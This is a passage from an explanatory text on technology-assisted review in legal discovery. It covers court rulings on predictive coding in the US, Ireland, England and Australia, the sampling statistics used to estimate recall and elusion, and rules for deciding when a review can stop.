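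The FDIC objected that it would never have accepted such narrow search terms if it had known that software would narrow the results again. It wanted Progressive, if it used the software at all, to run it on the full 1.8 million documents. Progressive refused because that would mean checking many more documents for privilege.

Magistrate Judge Peggy Leen, of the federal court in Nevada, rejected the plan. She accepted that predictive coding was "far more accurate" than human review or keywords, and said she would readily have approved it if the parties had agreed on an open process from the start. But Progressive had broken an agreement she had made into a court order, kept control of the training, and not followed all the software maker's recommended practices. Discovery was already months behind, and she expected any new protocol to cause more disputes.

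Leen ordered Progressive to hand over the 565,000 hits within 14 days, except those that a privilege filter caught. Progressive estimated that fewer than one in ten was relevant, but the full set would include the nearly 30 percent of relevant documents that the software would have missed. The FDIC had asked for all the hits and expected to read them in about a month by dividing the work among several law firms.

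In July 2014, two months after Leen's ruling, Magistrate Judge Brown in Tennessee allowed a similar change in *Bridgestone v. IBM*. Bridgestone had also agreed to keywords followed by human review, and there were millions of documents to read. Brown admitted he was letting it "switch horses in midstream", a phrase K&L Gates used in the title of *Court Allows Plaintiff to Switch Horses in Midstream* (2014). But Bridgestone had offered to show IBM its seed documents, and Brown made full openness a condition.

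Both companies wanted to use the software on keyword hits, so the quality of the method does not explain why only Bridgestone was allowed to. Leen and Brown were each reacting to how the company had behaved. In *Livingston*, the plaintiffs also complained that Chicago had never mentioned TAR during the negotiations, but Kim found that his earlier order covered only how to collect the emails, not how to review them.

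### When approval stopped being news

On March 2, 2015, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, Peck declared it "black letter law", meaning settled beyond serious argument, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. The two mining companies had agreed to use it, so he could have signed their protocol without writing an opinion. He wrote one only because people in the discovery business were so interested in the subject.

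Peck supported the claim with a list of cases from federal courts in several states, the Tax Court, and state courts in Virginia and Delaware. These were all trial courts, and in several of the cases the parties had agreed to use the software, so the judge didn't have to resolve a dispute over it. "Black letter law" therefore overstated how settled the question was. But Peck accurately predicted what judges would do. His list included Leen's refusal in *Progressive*, and even that decision praised the technology.

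By then, judges were also treating the software as a normal expense. In *Gabriel Technologies v. Qualcomm* (2013), a federal judge in California ordered the losing side to pay Qualcomm's legal costs, including more than $2.8 million for software-assisted review of almost 12 million records. He thought that the amount was reasonable and that the software had reduced the lawyers' hours.

In *Rio Tinto*, Peck also insisted that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or human review. He argued that parties would otherwise avoid TAR for fear of spending more on arguments in court than they saved on reading. This was fair, but the usual standard for the older methods was low. Few parties had measured what their keyword searches or contract lawyers missed, so holding TAR to the same standard could mean that nobody measured what it missed either.

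### Rulings that bind no other court

As US trial court decisions, these rulings did not bind other trial judges, even in the same courthouse. Appeals courts make binding law, but a party can rarely appeal a discovery order before the case ends, and most cases settle first. District judges review magistrate judges' discovery rulings, but under the deferential test that Carter applied in *Da Silva Moore*. In *Kleen*, for example, District Judge Leinenweber (2013) rejected the plaintiffs' objections to Nolan's later discovery order.

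The rulings spread because lawyers needed precedent to cite. A lawyer who must certify a reasonable inquiry is safer using a method that several judges have accepted, and a judge with no technical training can rely on a colleague who has already studied the subject. Peck was the most influential of these judges. *Judge Peck Party's Preference Trumps TAR Perspective*, Bloomberg BNA's report on *Hyles*, began, "When Magistrate Judge Andrew J. Peck speaks, the e-discovery world listens."

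Peck had such a reputation that he even got credit for other people's work. Leen had to amend her order in *Progressive* because it attributed a list of best practices for predictive coding to him. Equivio, which made the software Progressive wanted to use, had written the list.

Judges also drew on the same few studies. Leen, Peck and Judge Denise Cote in New York all cited Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article. Cote read it more carefully than most, noting in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. HSBC* (2014) that both human review and predictive coding "fell well short" of finding everything the parties might want. Because many of the judges had read the same article, the growing list of approvals could make the evidence look broader than it was.

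### Ireland, England and Australia

The article was also cited abroad. *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015) was a dispute between a failed bank and the family of the businessman Seán Quinn. Mr Justice Fullam of the Irish High Court let the bank use predictive coding over the family's objection, and an appeal failed. In a passage reproduced in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, he found predictive coding "at least as accurate as, and, probably more accurate than," manual review in large collections.

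Fullam supported this with Grossman and Cormack's study and "a further study" from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference. The figures he gave for the further study, 59.3 percent recall for human reviewers and 76.7 percent for the software teams, appear in Grossman and Cormack's same 2011 article, so he had counted one source twice. Master Matthews quoted the passage the next year in the English case *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, and the Supreme Court of Victoria in Australia also quoted it in *McConnell Dowell Constructors v. Santam*.

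English judges manage disclosure more closely than American ones. They decide early what each side must search for, and under the rules, the parties should discuss their software beforehand. In *Pyrrho*, both sides had agreed on predictive coding but still asked Matthews to approve it. He listed ten factors in its favor. Courts elsewhere had found the software useful, nothing showed that it was less accurate than the alternatives, and it would apply one senior lawyer's approach more consistently than a large team of junior reviewers could. Reading all of the more than three million documents would cost several million pounds, and the price of the software was proportionate to claims worth tens of millions. Matthews also noted that no English rule prohibited the software, that the parties had agreed on how to use it, and that there was time before trial to try something else if it failed.

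He found no significant argument against using the software, but neither party opposed it, so nobody had much reason to look for one. A few months later, in *Brown v. BCA Trading*, another English judge approved predictive coding over an objection.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, took judicial control further. In December 2016, Justice Vickery approved TAR in *McConnell Dowell*, a construction dispute with about 1.4 million documents to review. The court soon issued a practice note that lets judges order a party in a large case to use TAR, whether or not the parties consent. Four months before Vickery's ruling, Peck had held in *Hyles* that he could not force New York City to use it.

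## What a random sample can and cannot show

Most judges who approved predictive coding let the requesting party object later that the production was incomplete. The party can hardly do so without some evidence about documents it has never seen, and that evidence usually comes from a random sample. Someone reads a few thousand documents, and the parties use the results to estimate how much the review found and how much it missed.

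### Where 2,399 comes from

The *Da Silva Moore* protocol called for samples of 2,399 documents, and Oard and Webber note that the same number often appears in other protocols. The number comes from a standard formula for estimating a proportion, such as the share of a collection that is responsive.

Suppose the true share is p and someone draws n documents at random. The share of responsive documents in the sample will vary from one draw to the next, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95 percent of samples give a result within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. The margin of error, e, is therefore

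e = z √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

Nobody knows p in advance, so planners use 0.5, which makes p(1 − p) as large as it can be and the sample large enough for any p. For a margin of two percentage points:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 2,401

This assumes an infinite collection. In a finite one, the documents already read are no longer uncertain, so a slightly smaller sample is enough. For a collection of N documents, the corrected size is n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), where n is the uncorrected size. The result is 2,399 when N is three million, and it rounds to the same number for any N between about 2.3 and 3.8 million, though Oard and Webber attribute the 2,399 to a different way of calculating the interval.

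The correction is tiny because the margin depends on how many documents someone reads and hardly at all on the size of the collection. A sample of 2,399 is less than a tenth of one percent of three million documents, but a collection of 100,000 would still need a sample of 2,345.

The 95 percent means that if someone drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. It does not measure the share of documents found, though people in the trade have confused the two. Grossman and Cormack quote a 2013 comment in a legal technology publication that a party could skip at least 80 percent of a collection and "still be 95% confident of finding every relevant document", a claim that no sample of this kind could support.

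### From prevalence to recall

The two-point margin applies to a share of the whole sample, but recall is a share of only the responsive documents, and the sample may contain very few of those.

Suppose 1 percent of three million documents are responsive. A random sample of 2,399 will contain about 24 responsive documents. Because prevalence is far from 50 percent, the margin of error is much narrower than two percentage points, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 percent. Even so, the collection could contain anywhere from 19,000 to 45,000 responsive documents.

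If the review found 18 of the 24, the estimate of recall is 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 55 to 88 percent. If there are 30,000 responsive documents, the review may have missed between 3,600 and 13,500 of them. The other 2,375 documents in the sample do not affect the estimate of recall.

This interval uses the Wilson formula, so it can extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other. Webber (2012) explains in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that treating recall as a simple proportion in this way is valid only if every responsive document had the same chance of entering the sample. A random sample of the whole collection meets that condition.

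A narrower interval requires more responsive documents in the sample. The formula for n gives a good approximation of how many, with recall in place of p. At 75 percent recall, a margin of five points requires 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 288 responsive documents. Dividing 288 by the prevalence gives the number of documents someone has to read to find that many.

| Margin on recall of 75% | Responsive documents needed | Documents to read at 1% prevalence | Documents to read at 10% prevalence |
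|---|---|---|---|
| ±17 points | 24 | 2,400 | 240 |
| ±10 points | 72 | 7,200 | 720 |
| ±5 points | 288 | 28,800 | 2,880 |
| ±2 points | 1,801 | 180,100 | 18,010 |

At MSL's estimate of $5 a document, reading 28,800 documents would cost $144,000. MSL had wanted to spend $200,000 on its entire review. At this prevalence, a margin of two points on recall would require reading about 75 times as many documents as the 2,399 that many people probably thought were enough.

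Still, a sample of 2,399 documents can expose a serious failure, though it is too small to tell 70 percent recall from 80 percent. If the review had found only three of the 24 responsive documents in the sample, the interval for recall would run from about 4 to 31 percent, and even the top of that range would be poor.

Grossman and Cormack think that sampling to estimate the recall of a particular review is often futile. They say a party should first choose a method that has reliably achieved high recall in earlier tests. A high average is not enough, they add, because a method that finds everything four times out of five and nothing the fifth time averages 80 percent recall. Their advice is sensible, although they developed one of the methods that would benefit from it. Still, a sample might show that the lawyers in this case misunderstood the request or left out half the files, which earlier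 tests cannot show. That is a reason to draw one even if the confidence interval is wide.

### Sampling both sides of the cut-off

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that a party cannot check its review for missed documents by reading only what it produced, however many of those documents it reads. Two collections can have identical produced sets even if nothing in the first one's null set is responsive and everything in the second one's is. A test that uses only the produced documents must give the same result for both collections, so it cannot rule out the worse case.

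Drawing one sample from the whole collection avoids this problem, because most of the sample will come from the null set. The party then counts how many of the sample's responsive documents the review found. The software must not have trained on the sample, or it will do better on those documents than on the rest. Because the first sample in *Da Silva Moore* was also going into the seed set, it could have given a fair estimate of prevalence but not of recall.

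The other option is to sample the produced documents and the null set separately. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a template that litigants can adapt, sets out the steps:

1. Draw 400 documents at random from those the review marked responsive, and 3,400 from the null set.
2. Mix them together, and remove any sign of which set each document came from or how anyone coded it before.
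3. Have people read and code all 3,800.
4. Multiply the share of responsive documents in each sample by the size of the set it came from. This gives an estimate of the responsive documents found and an estimate of those missed.
5. Divide the number found by the total of found and missed. The protocol treats an estimated recall of 75 percent or more as high.

Suppose the review marked 45,000 documents responsive in a collection of three million. If 200 of a sample of 400 from these are in fact responsive, the review found about 22,500 responsive documents. The other 2,955,000 documents are the null set. If eight of the 3,400 sampled from it are responsive, the review missed about 6,950, and the estimated recall is 76 percent. With nine, the estimate would be 74 percent and the review would fall short of the threshold. Each responsive document in this sample represents about 869 in the null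 set, so the judgment on a single document can determine whether the review meets the threshold.

Webber's preferred method gives an interval of about 63 to 87 percent around the estimate of 76 percent. A single random sample of 3,800 documents from the whole collection would give about 59 to 86 percent around an estimate of 75 percent, so separate samples help only a little in this case. The null set makes up nearly the whole collection, and with either design most of the uncertainty comes from a few missed documents.

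The arithmetic for separate samples is also easier to get wrong. Webber tested nine ways of calculating the confidence interval for recall on simulated reviews modeled on the TREC legal track. The reviews had between 500,000 and 50 million documents, of which 0.3 to 11.5 percent were relevant. The method then in use in e-discovery assumed that estimates of recall follow a symmetrical bell curve. Its "95 percent" intervals contained the true recall only 86 percent of the time on average.

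The method Webber recommends starts with a weak assumption about how many responsive documents each set contains and updates it with the sample results. The computer draws 40,000 pairs of plausible totals for the two sets, calculates the recall for each pair, discards the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results, and uses the range of the rest as the interval. In the simulated legal reviews, these intervals contained the true recall 95 percent of the time, but they were 28 percentage points wide on average, even though the samples averaged about 4,000 documents.

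Webber also recalculated the intervals for TREC 2009, the source of the figures that judges in several countries cited as evidence for the software.

| Topic | Team | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201, prepay transactions | Waterloo | 77.8% | 45% to 93% |
| 202, accounting rule | Waterloo | 67.3% | 52% to 77% |
| 203, financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 62% to 88% |
| 204, destroying or keeping documents | H5 | 76.2% | 57% to 88% |
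| 207, football | Waterloo | 76.1% | 69% to 79% |

For Topic 201, the bell-curve method put the upper end of the interval at an impossible 107 percent. The intervals are wide mainly because the organizers sampled only a small fraction of the documents that no team retrieved, which made it hard to estimate how many of those were relevant. The 77 percent average that Mr Justice Fullam quoted in the Irish High Court is therefore less exact than it looks.

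A party can divide the null set into groups, for example by the software's score, and sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely. If most of the misses are there, this gives a better estimate from the same amount of reading. But because the lowest-scoring documents are sampled more lightly, a single miss found among them will add thousands to the estimated number of misses.

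### The elusion test

The elusion test samples only the null set, and the party passes if the share of responsive documents in that sample is below some ceiling. Oard and Webber say the test is attractive mainly because elusion is easy to estimate. The margin of two points does apply to that estimate.

But a low elusion does not mean high recall, as Judge Miller overlooked in *Biomet*. The two measures are related as follows:

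recall = 1 − (elusion × null set's share of the collection) / prevalence

If the null set makes up 90 percent of the collection and elusion is 3 percent, the missed documents amount to 2.7 percent of the collection. With those figures fixed, recall depends entirely on prevalence.

| Prevalence | Recall when elusion is 3% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 91% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |

If 2 percent of a collection is responsive, a process that finds nothing has an elusion of 2 percent, which falls below the 3 percent ceiling in *James v. Cerebras*, a case about review by a language model. A larger sample would not expose the failure. In a sample of 2,399 rejected documents, about 48 would be responsive, and the confidence interval on elusion would run from about 1.5 to 2.6 percent. The party could truthfully report that it was well below the ceiling, even if it had produced none of the 60,000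 responsive documents in a collection of three million.

Elusion also depends on how much irrelevant material the party collected. If a null set of one million documents contains 20,000 responsive ones, elusion is 2 percent. Adding a million irrelevant company newsletters to the null set cuts elusion to 1 percent, even though the review has found no more responsive documents. A party may have good reasons to collect broadly, but doing so makes the elusion test easier to pass.

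The same mistake has appeared in marketing. Grossman and Cormack quote a customer story from the software company kCura, in which reviewers reversed only 2 percent of the decisions to reject a document. The customer then "felt confident we had identified all potentially responsive documents".

A party that estimated prevalence at the start of the review can put that estimate into the formula with elusion to calculate recall, as the two *Da Silva Moore* samples would have allowed, but the result is imprecise. If a first sample of 2,399 documents contains 24 responsive ones and a later sample from the null set contains six, estimated recall is again about 75 percent, but the interval runs from roughly 40 to 90 percent. Checking whether the review found the original 24 would be better, as long as the software had not trained on them.

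The protocol from The Future Society/IEEE avoids the flaw when it tests keyword searches that run before the main review. It compares the number of responsive documents the keywords would exclude with the number they would keep, and treats a ratio of 10 percent or less as small. At the midpoints of Biomet's estimates, its keywords had excluded about 147,000 responsive documents and kept about 228,000, a ratio of 64 percent. Biomet would have failed this test even though its elusion was below 1 percent. Judge Miller already had the numbers needed for this calculation, although the protocol came out ten years after the ruling.

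### When the sample finds no misses

A party that finds no responsive documents in its sample of the null set can estimate an upper limit on how many the review is likely to have missed, but it can't conclude that the review found everything.

Let q be the share of the null set that is responsive. The chance that n random draws contain no responsive document is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident, one looks for the largest q that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time:

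(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, the left side is close to exp(−qn). So qn is about −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, and q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 draws contain no responsive documents, elusion could still be as high as 1 percent.

With 2,399 draws, the limit is about 0.125 percent. In a null set of 2.9 million documents, that means up to about 3,600 missed responsive documents. If the party has produced 30,000 responsive documents, its recall is at least 89 percent. If it has produced 1,200, recall could be as low as 25 percent, even though the sample contained no responsive documents.

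Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a smaller example in which the party has not read everything it marked as relevant. A process flags 30,000 of 100,000 items and rejects the other 70,000. A sample of 300 rejected items contains nothing relevant, and a sample of 500 flagged items contains 100 relevant ones. Simple division would put recall at 100 percent, but after allowing for chance in both samples, they can guarantee only that it is at least 85 percent. Based on their figures, that guarantee would have fallen to about 79 percent if one of the 300 rejected items had been relevant, and to about 75 percent if two had been.

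Webber points out that a party that reports only the estimate, without an interval, has an incentive to draw a small sample, because a small sample is less likely to contain a missed document. In one of Webber's examples, the process found 1,000 relevant documents in a collection of 102,000 and missed 3,000, so true recall is 25 percent. With samples of 100 documents each from the retrieved set and the null set (the documents not retrieved), the average estimate of recall is 31 percent. About one time in twenty, the null-set sample contains no relevant document, and the estimate is 100 percent.

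Choosing the documents more cleverly cannot improve the guarantee very much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider any test that can rule out m or more missed documents, including tests that use the documents already read to choose the next one and tests that also read everything produced. If the test may wrongly rule out m or more missed documents at most 5 percent of the time, and must pass a flawless review at least 95 percent of the time, then it must read an average of at least 0.9 × N₀/m documents from the null set when nothing is missing, where N₀ is the size of the null set. To rule out 3,600 missed documents among 2.9 million, that minimum is 725 documents. A plain random sample needs about 2,400, so there is some room for improvement, but both numbers double if the party halves m.

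All these guarantees also require the party to settle what it will produce before anyone reads the sample. If a party fails the test and retrains the software on the misses it found, it needs a fresh sample for the next test. Repeated testing during a review raises the same problem.

### Mistakes in reading the sample

The calculations so far assume that whoever reads the sample always judges responsiveness correctly. A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which documents are drawn, and a larger sample does not correct a reader's mistakes.

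Wrongly accepting documents distorts the estimates most when responsive documents are rare. In the earlier sample of 2,399 documents, 24 were responsive and the review found 18 of them. Suppose the reader recognizes all 24 but also wrongly accepts 1 percent of the other 2,375, or about 24 documents. Nearly all of these will come from the null set, because nearly all the documents do. The reader now counts 48 responsive documents, of which the review found 18. Estimated recall falls from 75 to 38 percent, and estimated prevalence doubles.

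The same error rate would hardly matter if 20 percent of the collection were responsive. The sample would contain about 480 responsive documents, 360 of them found, and the reader would wrongly mark about 19 others as responsive. Estimated recall would fall from 75 to 72 percent. An error rate of 1 percent is optimistic, however. In the 2008 TREC legal track, new assessors accepted 18 percent of a small sample of documents that earlier assessors had rejected, though some of those documents may have been borderline.

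A reader who overlooks responsive documents in the sample can make recall look higher than it is. If the reader overlooks them at random, the loss affects found and missed documents alike, and the estimate stays about the same. The estimate rises if the reader shares a mistake with the people who trained the software. Suppose the sample contains 24 responsive documents, and the software found 18 of them. Four of the six it missed are invoices, because its trainers wrongly believed that invoices fall outside the request. A reader with the same belief rejects those four, counts 20 responsive documents, and reports a recall of 90 percent instead of 75 percent.

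Hiding each document's origin and earlier coding, as The Future Society/IEEE recommend, keeps a reader from simply agreeing with the software, but it cannot correct a belief that the reader shares with the people who trained the software. Having a senior lawyer recheck the documents marked responsive takes little time, because there are few of them, and removes many of the wrongly accepted ones. If the lawyer rechecks only those documents, though, the invoices stay among the more than 2,000 that nobody looks at again, and the party corrects mainly the mistakes that make its recall look too low.

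Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a partial correction for a reader who overlooks responsive documents. If the reader is known to catch at least 80 percent of every kind of responsive document, dividing the limit on missed documents by 0.8 makes it valid again, which raises a limit of 3,600 to 4,500. Documents the reader wrongly accepts as responsive only make that limit more cautious. The correction does not fix an estimate of recall, however, because a reader who wrongly accepts produced documents also inflates the number of responsive documents found. It would not help with the invoices either, because the reader catches none of them.

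Grossman and Cormack conclude that a recall figure means little unless one knows who judged the documents. They regard 70 percent recall, measured against an independent reviewer's judgments, as near the most that exhaustive human reading could achieve, because competent reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. A team that checks its own work can score higher without having found more relevant documents. If everyone had to reach 75 percent recall, a careful party that hired an outsider to check its review could therefore fail, while a careless party that checked its own could pass.

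Grossman and Cormack also warn against measuring only the software. In *Global Aerospace*, Landow had promised a recall of at least 75 percent and later reported 81 percent. The margin of error was wide enough that the true figure could have been below 75 percent. The estimate also covered only the software's selection of documents, which people then read to decide which ones to hand over. An independent assessment suggested that these readers recognized about 70 percent of the relevant documents. Multiplying 0.81 by 0.70 gives a recall of about 57 percent for the whole review. Grossman and Cormack say they have no reason to doubt the quality of Landow's production. They use the example to show that the same review can be reported as 81 percent or 57 percent, depending on whether the human reading is counted.

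### One document that matters

Every measure discussed so far counts documents, so an email that proves the plaintiff's case counts as much as a calendar invitation. Oard and Webber observe that low recall is less worrying if a party produced all the important documents, and that high recall can be inadequate if the party missed a crucial one. Many responsive documents also repeat one another. For example, the responsive documents might be 900 copies and variants of a memo and three emails that contradict it. A review that found all the memos but none of the emails would have a recall of 99.7 percent.

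The Future Society/IEEE add a second check for this reason. Someone reads every missed document in the null-set sample and asks whether it could help decide a disputed issue, and whether the same information appears in documents the review found. The review passes if what it missed is marginal or available in those other documents. This check is closer to what the requesting party cares about than a percentage is, and it takes little work because there are usually only a few missed documents in the sample.

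Finding no important documents in a sample proves little about the rest of the null set. In the earlier example, the sample of 3,400 contained eight missed documents. Even if none of the eight is important, the rule of three implies that the null set of 2,955,000 could still contain up to about 2,600 important documents. Finding even one important document in the sample is much more informative, because it suggests that there are others like it.

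A case may depend on a single document, and random sampling is almost useless for finding it. Even if the review missed ten decisive documents in a null set of 2.9 million, a sample of 2,399 would have less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

A party would have to read 95 percent of the null set, or 2,755,000 documents, to be 95 percent confident of catching a single missed document. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's result, even the best test that guarantees this without assumptions about the documents would need to read about 2.6 million on average. That would take 26,000 hours at 100 documents an hour, nearly as long as reading the whole collection.

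## Deciding when the review can stop

In continuous active learning, reviewers read the highest-ranked documents first, so they find many responsive documents early and fewer as they go on. The review has no natural end, because a responsive document can still turn up after several hundred irrelevant ones. Someone eventually has to stop and leave the remaining documents unread for good, without knowing how many of them are responsive.

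Each responsive document tends to cost more to find than the last. At MSL's estimate of $5 to review a document, finding one more costs about $50 when one document in ten is responsive, and $500 when one in a hundred is. The producing party usually pays for the review, and the requesting party doesn't get any responsive documents still unfound when it stops.

### Watching the yield

The simplest rule is for lawyers to read a fixed number of documents and stop, as MSL proposed to do with its top-ranked 40,000. The party knows the cost in advance, but the same number may be far too low for one collection and wasteful for another.

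Another common rule is to stop when a batch contains too few responsive documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, tested a version based on industry practice, in which reviewers read 200 documents at a time and stop when 20 or fewer are responsive. A lawyer could defend this rule as proportionate because it limits the cost of finding the next responsive document. But it doesn't measure recall. A batch may contain few responsive documents because few are left to find, or because the classifier has run out of documents that resemble its training examples.

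In 2016, Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, proposed the knee rule, which compares a review's recent yield with its earlier yield. A graph of responsive documents found against documents read rises steeply at first and then bends. To locate the bend, the software draws a straight line from the start of the curve to its current end and picks the point on the curve farthest from that line. It then calculates

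slope ratio = (a / i) / ((b + 1) / (s − i))

where s is the number of documents read so far, i is the number read up to the bend, a is the number of responsive documents found up to the bend, and b is the number found since. Adding 1 to b avoids dividing by zero.

Suppose reviewers found 1,400 responsive documents in the first 2,000 they read and 74 in the next 500. The share that was responsive fell from 0.7 to about 0.15, and the ratio of the two is 4.7. If they read another 500 and find only 25 more, the share for all 1,000 documents after the first 2,000 is about 0.1, and the ratio rises to 7. The review stops when the ratio reaches 6, provided that reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents. If they have found fewer than 150 responsive documents, the required ratio is higher (156 minus the number found), because the share can drop by chance when there are few finds.

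Yang and Lewis's group compared these rules on 45 categories of Reuters news stories, with ten different starting documents for each. When the goal was 70 percent recall, the knee rule typically missed it by about 18 percentage points, above or below, and the batch rule missed by about 50. The group also compared the amount of reading under each rule with the least that could have reached the goal. If a rule stopped too early, they added the reading still needed. On average, the knee rule required 2.4 times the minimum and the batch rule 13.7 times. Waiting three more rounds before stopping cut the batch rule's figure to 5.2.

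Their own rule uses the classifier to estimate recall. It adds up the predicted probabilities of relevance for the documents already read and divides by the total for the whole collection. The more cautious version stops the review when the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval reaches the recall goal. At 70 percent recall it cost about the same as the knee rule, and unlike that rule, it can be set to any recall level. But the estimate depends on the classifier's scores for unread documents. On difficult topics, the classifier gave some relevant documents low scores, so the estimated recall was too high. An email about the collapsed hangar that never mentions a roof or a weld would probably rank low and add almost nothing to the estimate of what was missing.

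### Recovering a hidden sample

A random sample can supply evidence that does not come from the classifier. An obvious approach, according to *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023), is to estimate how many relevant documents the collection contains and stop after finding the desired share of them. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call a version of this seriously flawed because it ignores the error in the estimate. In the earlier example, a sample of 2,399 documents from three million gave an estimate of 30,000 responsive documents, but the true number could have been anywhere from 19,000 to 45,000. A party aiming for 75 percent recall would stop after finding 22,500. That would be only half of the responsive documents if there were 45,000, and if there were 19,000, the party would read the whole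 collection without reaching its target.

Cormack and Grossman's target rule avoids the estimate. Someone reads documents at random until they find ten responsive ones, and doesn't reveal to the software or the reviewers which ones they are. The review then proceeds as usual and stops when it has found all ten.

This works because the ten are chosen at random from all the responsive documents. The review could stop with less than 70 percent recall only if all ten were among the first 70 percent of responsive documents it found. The chance of that is about 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. Cormack and Grossman promised 70 percent recall with 95 percent confidence, and Lewis and colleagues calculate that ten documents are enough for slightly more than 74 percent recall at the same confidence level.

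The drawback of the target rule is the amount of random reading it requires. At 1 percent prevalence, reviewers must read about 1,000 random documents to find ten responsive ones, which is a small number for a large case. But one topic in Cormack and Grossman's tests had only 23 relevant documents among 902,434 news articles, and finding ten of those at random would take about 376,000 documents on average. Across 30 topics from emails, hacker forums and local news, the target rule required reviewing an average of 44,079 documents and the knee rule 5,244. The target rule reached 70 percent recall on every topic, and the knee rule did so on 28 of the 30.

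The knee rule had no such advantage when responsive documents were plentiful. On four topics from Governor Tim Kaine's emails, it required reviewing 172,774 documents on average, compared with 119,644 for the target rule, though it reached higher recall. On a collection with 249 topics, the target rule reached 70 percent recall only 89 percent of the time. With that many topics, the shortfall is too large to be due to chance, so either the figure or the simulation is probably wrong.

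### Why the first passing result is too high

Many parties use a simpler test than recovering the whole sample. After every batch, they check what share of the hidden documents the review has found, and they stop the first time that share reaches the goal. The resulting recall figure is too high on average, even if the sample is perfectly random and nobody makes a coding mistake.

Suppose the goal is 80 percent recall and the hidden sample contains ten responsive documents. The party stops when the review finds the eighth of these, and it reports 80 percent recall. If all the responsive documents are lined up in the order the review would find them, the ten hidden ones divide the line into 11 stretches of equal average length. The eighth hidden document comes at the end of the eighth stretch, so true recall at that point averages 8/11, or 73 percent, and has a 68 percent chance of being below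 80 percent.

The error arises because the party uses the sample to decide when to stop. Estimated recall stays at 70 percent until the eighth document is found, then jumps to 80, and the party always stops just after the jump. If it had decided in advance to stop after 20,000 documents and then counted, the estimate would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, with no consistent bias. A larger sample reduces the bias. With 100 hidden documents, true recall averages 79 percent when the eightieth is found.

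Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues identified the same problem in training classifiers in *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (2013). As lawyers code more documents, a classifier's measured performance on a fixed test sample fluctuates above and below its true performance. A team that stops training at the first good result is more likely to stop when the measurement is too high. In a companion paper, *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (2013), Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues complain that several e-discovery products make this mistake too easy by graphing test results during training.

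Drawing a new sample each time does not solve the problem if the party keeps testing until it passes. Suppose 1 percent of the null set is responsive, and the party passes if a sample of 300 contains no responsive document. The chance of passing is about 5 percent. If the party draws ten samples and the review does not improve between them, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. In practice, the party would retrain on any misses, so the review might improve, but the passing result would still exaggerate the improvement.

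Bagdouri's group recommends separating training from the official test. A party can use any method to decide when the classifier is ready, including repeated tests. It then fixes the size of a new random sample, has people code it, and uses it once for the official test. This keeps the official result valid, but the group warns that a failed test may lead to expensive extra work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari are more flexible, allowing a party to compare several cut-offs on one sample if it has listed them and the testing procedure in advance.

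### Stopping with a guarantee

Lewis's group found a way to keep checking after every batch. The party decides before the review how many of the hidden documents it must find, and sets that number high enough to allow for bad luck. For a hidden sample of r responsive documents and a recall goal t, the required number is the smallest j for which

P(X ≥ j) ≤ 0.05

where X is the number of successes in r independent trials, each with probability t. This limits the chance of stopping below the goal to 5 percent. The party can look at the count as often as it likes, because looking does not change j.

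The rule gives these stopping points for 80 percent recall. The average recall in the fourth column follows from the same reasoning as the 8/11 above.

| Responsive documents in the hidden sample | Simple rule stops at | Guaranteed rule stops at | Average true recall under the guaranteed rule | Random documents to read at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 24 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
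| 50 | 40 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 127 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 366 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

With 30 hidden documents, the party has to find four more of them than the simple rule requires. Those four may be deep in the ranking, where responsive documents are rare, so finding them can take a lot of reading. The party can reduce that reading by paying for a larger sample, which lets it stop closer to 80 percent.

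Lewis and his colleagues tested the trade-off on nine categories in about 161,000 news stories, with 100 random samples of each size. In one difficult category, where 3 percent of the stories were relevant, the worst result with a sample of 14 was a total of 152,324 documents to review, nearly the size of the whole collection. A sample of 129 gave the lowest worst-case total. But in a category about Algeria, only 0.24 percent of the stories were relevant, and the classifier found all of them within 6,400 documents. The smallest sample required the least reviewing in that category, because random examples took a lot of reviewing to find and overshooting added little.

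Small samples are also more sensitive to coding errors. If the party must find all 14 hidden documents and someone has wrongly coded one of them as responsive, the software may rank that document near the bottom, and reviewers could read almost everything before reaching it. A party that needs 28 out of 30 can leave two unfound. The guarantee depends on the sample being coded correctly.

Lewis and colleagues say that the lack of valid stopping rules had discouraged the use of continuous active learning in some legal settings. They cite the US Department of Justice's model agreement for antitrust cases, which covered only reviews that finish training before applying a cut-off.

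### Training a program to stop

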